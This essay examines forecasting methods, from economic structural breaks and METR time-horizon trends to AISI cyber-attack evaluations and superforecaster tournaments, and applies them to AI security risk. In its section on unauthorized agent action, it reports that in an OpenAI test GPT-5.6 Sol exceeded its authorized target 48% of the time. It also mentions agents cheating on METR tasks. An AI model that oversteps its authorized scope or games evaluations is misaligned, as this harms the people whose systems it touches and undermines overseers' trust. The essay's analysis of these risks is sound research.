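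A new policy doesn't always change behaviour quickly, though. In October 1979 the US Federal Reserve began a much harsher campaign against inflation. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard found little direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982, but a substantial effect on the relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates. Bond investors seem to have adjusted sooner than the people who set wages. An economist may therefore correctly expect a shift without knowing when it will come.

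AI companies face the same problem when they use data on misuse to choose safeguards. Suppose 80% of the accounts a company catches planning cyberattacks are free trials. Ending free trials would prevent less of this misuse than the company might expect from that figure. The company measured it while attackers could get free trials, and many of them would pay or use stolen accounts once the trials ended.

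### Location shifts and forecasts that adapt

The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry developed a more general account of forecast failure, in which the cause of a change matters less than its effect on the average. A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, which makes a model fitted to past data misleading. They call a break that moves the long-run average a location shift. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, explain that leaving something out of a model rarely causes forecast failure by itself, but structural breaks do, especially location shifts.

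If a growth model leaves out oil prices, its constant term absorbs their average effect. The model will make errors when oil prices jump, but it made similar errors in the past, so its users already know roughly how far to trust it. If oil becomes permanently more expensive, however, the constant is wrong and the forecasts miss in the same direction year after year.

Suppose growth has averaged 3% and then permanently shifts to −1%. The table shows how far four forecasting rules miss in each of the first five years after the shift. The last column shows their average squared error in normal times, assuming growth varies independently each year around its average with a standard deviation of one percentage point.

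| Forecasting rule | Misses after the shift, in points | Average squared error in normal times |
|---|---|---|
| Always the old average (φ = 0) | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1 |
| Halfway back to the old average (φ = 0.5) | 4, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.25 |
| No change from last year (φ = 1) | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Old average plus the mean of its last four errors | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.25 |

After a break that shifts the economy's average, a model that pulls its forecasts back to the old average keeps missing, even if it described the economy well before. A no-change forecast, which repeats the latest value, misses only once, when the break happens. This crude method can therefore beat a sophisticated model after a break, even though it doesn't explain how the economy works. The sophisticated model is still useful for questions a no-change forecast cannot help with, such as what a tax cut would do.

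The rule in the bottom row is a form of intercept correction, in which forecasters add a model's recent errors to its next forecast. If the model forecast 3% and growth was −1%, they could subtract all four points from the next forecast or, as in the table, spread the correction over several years. This changes only the model's level. Forecasters can also reduce the influence of the old average by fitting the model to recent years alone or by using it to forecast changes in growth instead of growth itself.

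All of these methods make forecasts less accurate in normal times, because they correct for each year's error and some of that error is noise. Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, warn that the corrections can reduce a systematic error only by making forecasts more variable. With the figures in the table, the no-change forecast has twice the squared error of the old average until a shift occurs.

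These methods also do badly when a shock is temporary. A no-change forecast for Saudi Arabia in 2027 would be another 3.3% fall. The IMF assumes that the Strait of Hormuz will reopen in March and, as Gulf News reports, forecasts growth of 7.9%. The IMF may be wrong about the strait, but a no-change forecast leaves out any effect of a reopening.

All four rules miss by the full four points in the first year. Adaptive methods can reduce later misses only after the first one, so they cannot foresee a break. Economics Observatory illustrates this with a simple time-series model of UK output. It fits the model to data from 2017 to 2019 and uses it to forecast every month of 2020. Such models usually do reasonably well in forecasting competitions, but the data from those three calm years contained no sign of a pandemic, and UK output fell by about a quarter between February and April 2020.

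### The M forecasting competitions

Since 1982 the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organized the M competitions, in which teams forecast the withheld final part of thousands of data series. In the first three, simple methods did well. The fourth, in 2018, had 100,000 series, mostly on business, finance and the economy. According to *The M4 Competition*, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods combined several approaches, mostly statistical ones.

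Combining forecasts helps because their errors partly cancel. If two forecasts each have an average squared error of 4 and their errors are independent, the average squared error of their mean is 2. If both have the same error, it stays at 4. Forecasters often make the same error at a turning point, which is why the recession forecasts in the survey by Consensus Economics were poor even though each was an average of many forecasts.

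In the 2018 competition, methods that used only machine learning did worse than standard statistical ones, INSEAD Knowledge reports. The winner was a hybrid that used a statistical method to track the level of each series and a neural network to learn patterns that many series shared. It was almost 10% more accurate than the organizers' benchmark, which was a combination of methods.

By the fifth competition, in 2020, machine learning dominated. Teams forecast the daily sales of thousands of Walmart products, and most of the leading teams used decision trees trained on many products at once. The winner's errors were more than 20% smaller than those of the best standard method. Walmart's data suited machine learning because the series were closely related and came with prices and holiday dates. A security company that counts blocked login attempts at thousands of customers has similar data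 and could expect similar gains. Nobody has such data on major AI incidents. Also, a method's average accuracy over thousands of series is little guide to its accuracy on the few whose patterns change abruptly.

### Possible breaks in AI security

Economics is the closest of the three older disciplines to AI security, because in both fields people change the rules and respond to the changes, and forecasts can alter what people do. But economists have far better data. National statistical offices publish output figures every quarter, so forecasters soon learn of their mistakes. Alogoskoufis and Smith could study 130 years of British data, while the index of AI incidents that Trout and colleagues presented had three annual values.

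Some breaks in AI would be hard for outsiders to predict. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning (a form of trial and error) to reason at length before answering. People inside the company had known about the method for months, but outside forecasters had little more than rumours. A forecaster with access to AI laboratories might get useful warning of the next such method, though even its developers may not know how much it will help attackers.

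The release of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is another possible break. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't ban them or monitor what they ask. Past figures on banned accounts then become a poor guide to misuse. Companies often announce releases in advance, but leaks come without notice. Meta gave researchers restricted access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and about a week later the weights had leaked publicly.

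Export rules are easier to anticipate because governments usually publish them before they apply. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule limiting exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, with compliance due from 15 May. Two days before that deadline, a new administration announced it would rescind the rule. An official date is good evidence that a break may come, but forecasters still have to estimate its probability.

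How much warning forecasters would get of a pause in AI training depends on its cause. Negotiations between governments would probably become public, but a company could stop training within hours of an accident. Forecasters would also have to consider the end of the pause. If researchers had kept improving their methods in the meantime, the first models trained afterwards might be unusually capable, and a trend fitted to data from the pause would underestimate them.

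When forecasters can see a possible break coming, they can prepare conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an event if some other stated thing happens. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company will release a powerful model's weights this year. If it does, a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a major intrusion, and if it doesn't, 5%. The overall probability is

0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 5% = 10%

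If the company releases the weights, the forecaster can move to 30% that day, whereas an adaptive method could adjust only after new intrusions appeared in the data. The 30% is the weak point because it rests mainly on judgement, and nobody can score it if the release never happens.

Adaptive methods are useful for events that happen often. If a company's weekly count of blocked attacks doubles from 100 to 200 and stays there, a forecast that repeats last week's count is wrong for only one week. Changes in the rate of rare events are much harder to detect. If major intrusions go from one every five years to one a year, two in a single year would be strong evidence of a break, because the chance of two or more in a year was less than 2% at the old rate. But even at the new rate that chance is only 26%, so several dangerous years could pass before the change could be detected from the count.

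## Extrapolating trends in AI capability

The abilities of AI models are easier to track than rare intrusions, because companies release new models every few months and researchers test many of them. To extrapolate a trend from these test results, a forecaster chooses a measure of ability, fits a growth curve to past results and extends the curve to a future date. The forecaster then has to argue that a system at the projected level could do something that matters for security, such as breaking into a company's network without human help.

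If the measure doubles at a steady rate, the projection is

future level = present level × 2^(t/d)

where t is the time ahead and d is the doubling time.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A time horizon can keep rising for as long as METR can supply longer tasks, whereas an ordinary test stops being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly.

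METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. It starts with more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a computer can check. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.

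METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the length of the task. One way to write it is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (m/h)^β)

where m is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has an h of 320 minutes and a β of 1. Its chance of completing an 80-minute task is 1/(1 + 80/320) = 80%, so its 80% time horizon is 80 minutes.

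A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, which the agent usually finishes several times faster than people. It also averages over very uneven abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it always solved about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours and never solved another third. The human times come from people new to each project, so an employee who knows the code may need much less time.

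### One table, three forecasts

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new time horizon estimates based on a larger set of tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated time horizon of 320 minutes. A forecaster can get three different doubling times from these estimates, depending on how far back the trend starts.

| Models used to fit the curve | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Projected time horizon, November 2026 |
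|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 92 hours |

In the bottom row, the doubling time is 89 days, so 320 minutes doubles 365/89 = 4.1 times in a year, which multiplies it by about 17. After two years, the slowest trend gives 71 hours and the fastest gives about 1,570 hours, or nine months of full-time work.

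The usual margin of error does not cover this disagreement, because it is calculated on the assumption that the forecaster has chosen the right period. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a later fit to the models since 2023, with a doubling time of 129 days and a range of 104 to 158 days. From the same starting point, that range gives 26 to 61 hours, much narrower than the 19 to 92 hours in the table.

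The choice between the long record and the recent one depends on whether the cause of the recent growth will last, which more data cannot settle in time to help. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, and expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. A forecaster who agrees should give more weight to the long record, but one who expects AI companies to find another method as productive should prefer the recent record, although it rests on fewer models.

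Forecasters also have to choose the shape of the curve. METR found that steady doubling fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the curve can't be taken literally as a forecast. An S-shaped curve must eventually apply if progress has a ceiling, but its early part looks like steady doubling, so small changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

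### What METR measured in 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared about ten weeks after Opus 4.5 and had a time horizon of about 12 hours. METR first estimated 14.5 hours, according to Metavert, but lowered the figure after correcting a mistake in its curve fitting. Even the fastest of the three trends would have given 9 hours by the model's release. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, titled her next post on the subject *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

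In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. To estimate a 50% time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. If a model solves nearly all the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve beyond its data, and one faulty task can change the estimate by many hours. The human times for the longest tasks were also weak, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

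METR published an update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

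Astra came out in early September, when the three projections stood at about 15, 24 and 48 hours. A 40-hour week is closest to the fastest projection, 48 hours. This comparison is rough, because the new task set differs from the old one and the human times for the new set's longest tasks are estimates.

The doubling time seems more trustworthy than the time horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make every time horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every value by the same amount leaves the growth rate unchanged. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 would shift the forecast date for any given time horizon by just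 over four months. But if METR used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, the error would grow with task length and distort the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

### A cyber trend that broke

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, keeps a similar record for cyberattack skills. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. AISI measures the 80% time horizon and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

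In November 2025 AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was 80% reliable on tasks that take experts about 16 minutes. Six months of growth would raise that task length to 27 minutes at the slower rate and 39 at the faster one. Mythos Preview, unveiled about six months later, succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more.

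Six tasks are too few to show how far beyond the trend that is. A model with a 61% chance of solving each task would still solve all six about 5% of the time, if the tasks are independent. AISI considers it unclear whether the two models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But all the models in that check came from before the break. AISI does not present its curve as a prediction, but a ministry that had planned around the 8-month figure would have been badly wrong within half a year.

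Test conditions can also change a result as much as a new model does. Without the token limit, models succeed so often on AISI's tasks that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard supporting software and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A forecaster who mixed results from the two set-ups could mistake a change in software for a leap in ability. A test also cannot measure further progress once a model reaches the maximum score, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra did on the cyber test ExploitBench.

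AISI also runs longer simulations, in which a model must carry an attack through a small corporate network. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first to complete a second simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had improved the model without releasing a new one, so a forecaster who watches only for launches can miss this kind of improvement.

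### Why forecasters still extrapolate

Forecasters who distrust these trends still need a number, and the obvious alternatives did worse in 2026. A forecast of no change from November 2025 would have put the time horizon at about 5 hours in September. If the true figure was about 40 hours, that forecast was too low by a factor of seven or eight, while even the slowest trend was too low by a factor of less than three. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's series "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to *Against the METR graph*, a Transformer article critical of how people use the series.

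Separate measurements also give similar growth rates. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results at 80% reliability since late 2024, close to its own 4.7 months for cyber tasks. The two organizations use different tasks and human completion times, so a mistake in one set cannot explain both results. But they test many of the same models, and both prefer tasks a computer can score, so they could share a bias towards the kind of work AI does best.

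A 2020 finding by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI partly explains this steadiness. They found that a language model's errors in predicting text fell in a regular way as developers increased its size, training data and computing power. AI companies have raised these inputs year after year. Forecasters cannot tell from this regularity in text prediction when a model will learn to attack a network, but it is a reason to expect progress to continue while the inputs keep growing.

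A trend can speed up if AI systems start to do much of the research that improves them. METR investigated this from inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI assistance probably caused most of the acceleration. If a time horizon that had been doubling every four months began doubling every two, it would grow 64-fold in a year instead of 8-fold.

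Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that critics question METR's independence because its access depends on the company's cooperation. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. If they are right, the faster pace will last only while the higher spending continues.

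### Smooth averages and abrupt abilities

An overall trend can be steady even when particular abilities change suddenly. Suppose an index averages a hundred abilities, and one of them, writing a working attack on a power-grid controller, goes from 0% to 100% success between two models. That jump raises the index by only one point. If other abilities make similar jumps at other times, the index climbs smoothly, and forecasters can't tell from it when the dangerous ability will arrive.

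In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" of language models. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, small models scored near zero and larger ones suddenly did well. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that most of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model can get steadily better at individual digits long before its score rises. When they gave partial credit, many of the jumps became gradual improvements.

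The same arithmetic applies to the 32-step simulation. If a model has the same chance s of completing each step and cannot retry, its chance of completing the attack is s³². That is about 3% when s is 90%, 19% when s is 95%, and 52% when s is 98%. An improvement of eight percentage points on each step therefore takes completed attacks from rare to more likely than not.

Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a jump in a model's score need not mean a jump in the model's underlying ability. The all-or-nothing score still matters to defenders, because an intruder who completes only half the steps may do little damage. Partial scores are useful as early warning. AISI publishes both the average number of steps completed and the number of full completions, and the average can rise well before the number of full completions does. This warning works only if testers have already divided the dangerous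 task into steps, which they cannot do for an attack nobody has thought of.

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. No unit of AI ability always represents the same amount of improvement, whereas a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. Claims that progress is "exponential" or "hitting a wall" may therefore describe the scale more than the systems. Time horizons partly avoid this problem because hours have a meaning outside the test. Even so, going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may matter little to an attacker, while going from ten hours to twenty may allow a complete intrusion. Forecasters can avoid some of this problem by asking about a fixed achievement, such as whether any model will complete a named simulation in at least five of ten attempts by June.

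### From test scores to real work

AI companies' own records suggest that test results overstate what models can do in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks its coding agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% time horizon on this work would be only a few hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks.

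In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the time horizon for real tasks at 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He finds that estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times too high, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR uses people who are new to each project. Real tasks are also messier, and success on them is harder to judge. Newsroom America reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

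Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% time horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implied. Growth looks faster in OpenAI's figures for longer tasks, where success rates are lower. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could complete at those lower rates more than doubled in seven months. Both growth rates are uncertain, because researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents during that time.

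The lower success rates may be more relevant to security. An attacker with a thousand possible targets can accept failure on most of them, unless failed attempts alert the defenders, whereas a company that wants to replace an employee needs a system that nearly always works. Naam's figures are therefore better evidence against rapid automation of research than against a rise in attacks.

### From ability to event

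Whether an attack happens depends on several conditions besides a model's ability to carry it out, and cost is the easiest of these to estimate. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its network simulations. If a million tokens cost $10, an attempt that used the full allowance would cost $1,000, and with three successes in ten, each completed attack would cost about $3,300. A gang expecting a large ransom could easily pay that, but one that earns a few hundred dollars per victim would lose money.

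Attackers also need access to the model. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organizations first, and developers can refuse dangerous requests or ban the accounts that make them. Criminals may therefore be unable to use a capability until some time after the best model reaches it. If the models that anyone can download are eight months behind the leading model and time horizons double every four months, an attacker who relies on downloaded models has a quarter of the leading model's time horizon. Theft of the leading model's weights would remove this delay immediately.

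Forecasters can't infer what attackers want from capability trends. Criminals may keep using stolen passwords for as long as those work, and a state may save a new technique for a war. In either case, a forecaster who looks only at ability could expect attacks too early.

Defence may be the most important factor, but the tests cover it least. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model started with access that a real intruder would first have to gain. Better models also help defenders find flaws in their own software. If defenders get a new model months before attackers do and fix the flaws it finds, successful intrusions could fall even as models' measured ability rises. Hospitals and small companies that cannot install fixes quickly would benefit least. AISI is adding active defences to its simulations, which should make the results a better guide to attacks on protected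 networks.

Unauthorized action by an AI agent requires no outside attacker, so it depends much less on access and criminal interest. It depends on the agent's tendencies as well as its capabilities, and the two can move in opposite directions. In a test that OpenAI designed after the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time without its production safeguards. The more capable Astra did so in 0% of cases, according to OpenAI. A forecast of this behaviour based on the capability trend would have got the direction wrong. Extrapolating the improvement would be equally risky, since this is one company's test of its own models, and OpenAI later abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

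## Forecasting wars and political crises with tournaments and statistical models

Capability trends are little help in predicting what governments and armed groups will decide to do. Researchers forecast such decisions mainly with forecasting tournaments and statistical conflict models. In a tournament, many people give probabilities for the same questions, and the organizers score their accuracy. A conflict model estimates the risk of violence from data on past fighting and conditions in each country.

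### The Good Judgment Project

Philip Tetlock began asking political experts for probabilities in the 1980s. By 2003 he had collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. A typical question had three possible answers: no change, more of something (such as political freedom), or less of it. On average, the experts scored slightly worse than they would have by giving each answer a one-in-three chance. The more accurate experts distrusted grand theories and combined several explanations, according to fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of more than a hundred books and articles.

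In 2010 IARPA announced Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a programme in which research teams competed to find the best way to collect and combine probabilities for world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers, many through professional societies and science blogs, to answer questions such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011.

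The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams, to measure the effects of training and teamwork. The training took about an hour and taught people to start from base rates and comparable cases. fp21 reports that untrained forecasters were 36% more accurate than random guessing and trained ones 41%. If these figures are reductions in the Brier score, training lowered the score from 64% of a random guesser's to 59%, an improvement of about 8%.

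Putting forecasters in teams helped more. Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015) reports that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year. Members shared evidence online and criticized each other's reasoning. The benefit tends to disappear when a leader makes the decisions or an overconfident member sways the group.

At the end of each year, the project put its most accurate 2% of forecasters in teams and called them superforecasters. About 70% of them stayed in the top 2% the next year, according to Tetlock and Gardner. Luck contributes to the best scores in any year, but if it had been the main cause, most of these people would have dropped out of the top group. Their new teammates may have helped them, so the 70% figure probably overstates how stable individual skill is.

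Accurate forecasters also updated their probabilities more often. Part of their advantage comes simply from updating, because a question gets easier as its deadline approaches, and someone who never returns to it keeps an outdated answer.

### Pooling the forecasts

The project's accuracy also depended on how it combined its forecasts. In *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, Martin (2026) applied a standard method to 694,442 of these forecasts, made by 9,480 people on 303 questions. The method keeps the most recent 72% of forecasts on a question and takes a weighted average. A forecaster's weight is an accuracy score multiplied by an updating score, each between 0.1 and 1, so someone with the lowest possible scores has a hundredth of the weight of someone with the highest.

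The last step pushes the average, p, away from 50%:

final probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 1.5, the value Martin used, a pooled 80% becomes 89% and a pooled 10% becomes 3.6%. Forecasters call this adjustment extremizing. Suppose five people each have a different reason to think a ceasefire will hold, and each says 80%. Someone who knew all five reasons would be more than 80% sure, but the average is still 80%. If all five had read the same news report, their agreement would add no evidence, and the formula would make the forecast overconfident.

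Extremizing has a large effect on forecasts of rare events. A pooled forecast of 2% becomes 0.3%, so an analyst who used an extremizing constant taken from ordinary political questions could cut the estimated risk of a disaster to about a seventh without any new evidence.

Martin also built more complex models, but none beat the extremized average, which had an area under the ROC curve of 98.5%. This figure probably overstates how well the method would work for early warning, because the data include forecasts made a day before a question closed, when the answer was often nearly certain.

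### Did they beat analysts with secret information?

In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts with access to classified information such as intercepted messages. The main published evidence is a 2015 analysis by Goldstein and colleagues, which compared the project's forecasts with prices in a prediction market inside the US intelligence agencies, where staff with security clearances bet on the same questions. The project's best method of pooling forecasts had a Brier score roughly a third lower than the market's (lower scores are better).

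Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin objected in 2022 that this comparison does not separate the forecasters' skill from the effect of how their forecasts were combined. The project's figure came from a weighted, extremized pool of forecasts, many of them from people who were not superforecasters. The analysts' figure was the price in a market with little trading. When the project's volunteers traded in their own prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts.

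Much of the 30% may therefore come from better pooling. The evidence supports fp21's weaker claim that people with classified information did no better than outsiders, but even this may not hold for every kind of question. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, US agencies with secret sources warned of the attack while many outside experts doubted it.

### How accuracy falls with time

Political forecasts become less accurate as the event gets further away, though accuracy falls more slowly for skilled forecasters. In 2015 Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In Tetlock's earlier study, the experts' accuracy fell close to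 chance for forecasts three to five years ahead.

Expertise may still help over longer periods when the subject changes slowly. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, some for 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

### ViEWS and its competitions

A statistical model can produce new forecasts for every country every month, which a panel of volunteers can't do. Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run the best-known public model, ViEWS (the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System). Its most important input is the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's record of deaths in armed conflict. Other inputs describe each country's population, economy and political institutions. ViEWS combines the results of several models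 that use different sets of these inputs.

Each month ViEWS publishes forecasts of the number of deaths from fighting in each of the next 36 months. The forecasts cover countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, squares about 55 km across. It also estimates the probability that fighting in a country will kill at least 25 people in a given month.

Forecasts of deaths need a score for quantities. The main one in the latest ViEWS competition is the continuous ranked probability score, an extension of the Brier score:

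score = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

Here y is the number of deaths that occurred, and X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecast gives a 90% chance of no deaths next month and a 10% chance of 100. It scores 1 if nobody dies and 81 if 100 people die. A forecast of certain peace scores 0 in the first case and 100 in the second. The first forecast is therefore 1 point worse in a quiet month and 19 points better in a violent one, so its average score is better only if more than one month in twenty is violent. As with the Brier score, a forecast of zero deaths can beat one that allows for violence.

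In the first ViEWS competition, teams forecast in advance how violence in Africa would change between October 2020 and March 2021. Paola Vesco and colleagues reported in 2022 that a simple combination of the entries was more accurate than the average entry. Pooling thus helped statistical models as it had helped people. The second competition asked for full probability distributions for July 2024 to June 2025. One benchmark sampled its forecasts from each country's death tolls over the previous twelve months. This method suits a country in a long war, but it assigns zero probability to violence in a country that has had a peaceful year.

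### New wars are the hard part

Recent violence is the best single predictor of future violence, so a model can score well without predicting any new war. Suppose 30 of 190 countries are at war, 95% of those wars continue next year, and 1% of the peaceful countries go to war. A forecast that nothing will change will be right for about 98% of countries. It will correctly predict 28 or 29 of next year's roughly 30 wars, but none of the new ones.

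The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting war in previously peaceful countries "the hard problem". They extracted topics from about four million newspaper articles and trained a model to estimate the risk of conflict from those topics. The topics gave useful warning because news coverage can change before anyone is killed.

Such warnings are still mostly false alarms. In the example, suppose the warnings cover 16 of the 160 peaceful countries, and half of the new wars start in those 16. Each then has a 5% risk of war, so on average about 15 of them will stay at peace. Acting on the warnings may still be worthwhile. If a prevention programme costs $10 million and halves the risk of a war that would cost $1 billion, its average benefit is $25 million at a 5% risk. At the ordinary 1% risk, the benefit is $5 million, which is less than the programme costs. Mueller and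 Rauh evaluate their forecasts by weighing costs in this way.

Events in 2025 fit the same pattern. The wars in Ukraine and Sudan continued, as any model based on recent deaths would have forecast. Thailand and Cambodia, which had last fought seriously in 2011, exchanged fire for five days in July, and dozens of people died. Before a skirmish killed a Cambodian soldier that May, news reports of the growing dispute gave some warning, but recent death counts along the border gave almost none.

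Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann warned in *Science* in 2017 against expecting more data and machine learning to remove these limits. Wars are rare, their causes interact, and political systems change, so a pattern from one period may not hold in the next. Better data have improved forecasts most where fighting has already begun.

### How ForecastBench tests AI systems

AI systems built on language models now compete in tournaments. They search the news, reason about a question and give a probability. The better ones combine several models. Early claims that they matched superforecasters came mostly from backtests, in which a system forecasts questions that have already resolved. Answers can leak into a backtest if the model's training data cover the outcome or if its search tool finds an article published after the event.

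ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this by asking only about the future. Each round has 250 market questions from prediction platforms and 250 dataset questions that software generates from public data, such as share prices and counts of conflict events. On 16 July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large as the measured one would appear 41% of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. This result is consistent with equal skill but doesn't prove it.

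Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts date from a single exercise in July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, although teamwork and updating had been important to their success. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute itself says the comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

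A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed to a bias in the other direction. The benchmark compared a single model's forecast with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, and a crowd's median usually beats its typical member. This objection applies less to Cassi, which combines several models.

Another objection is that forecasters on the main leaderboard, human or AI, could see the prediction platform's own probability from ten days before the forecasts were due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, calculates what a forecaster would score by copying that probability. The table uses ForecastBench's index, where higher is better. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score) after an adjustment for difficulty.

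| Forecasts on market questions, August 2026 | Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the platform's probability | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the platform's probability | 68.1 |
| The platform's probability, copied | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, from 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

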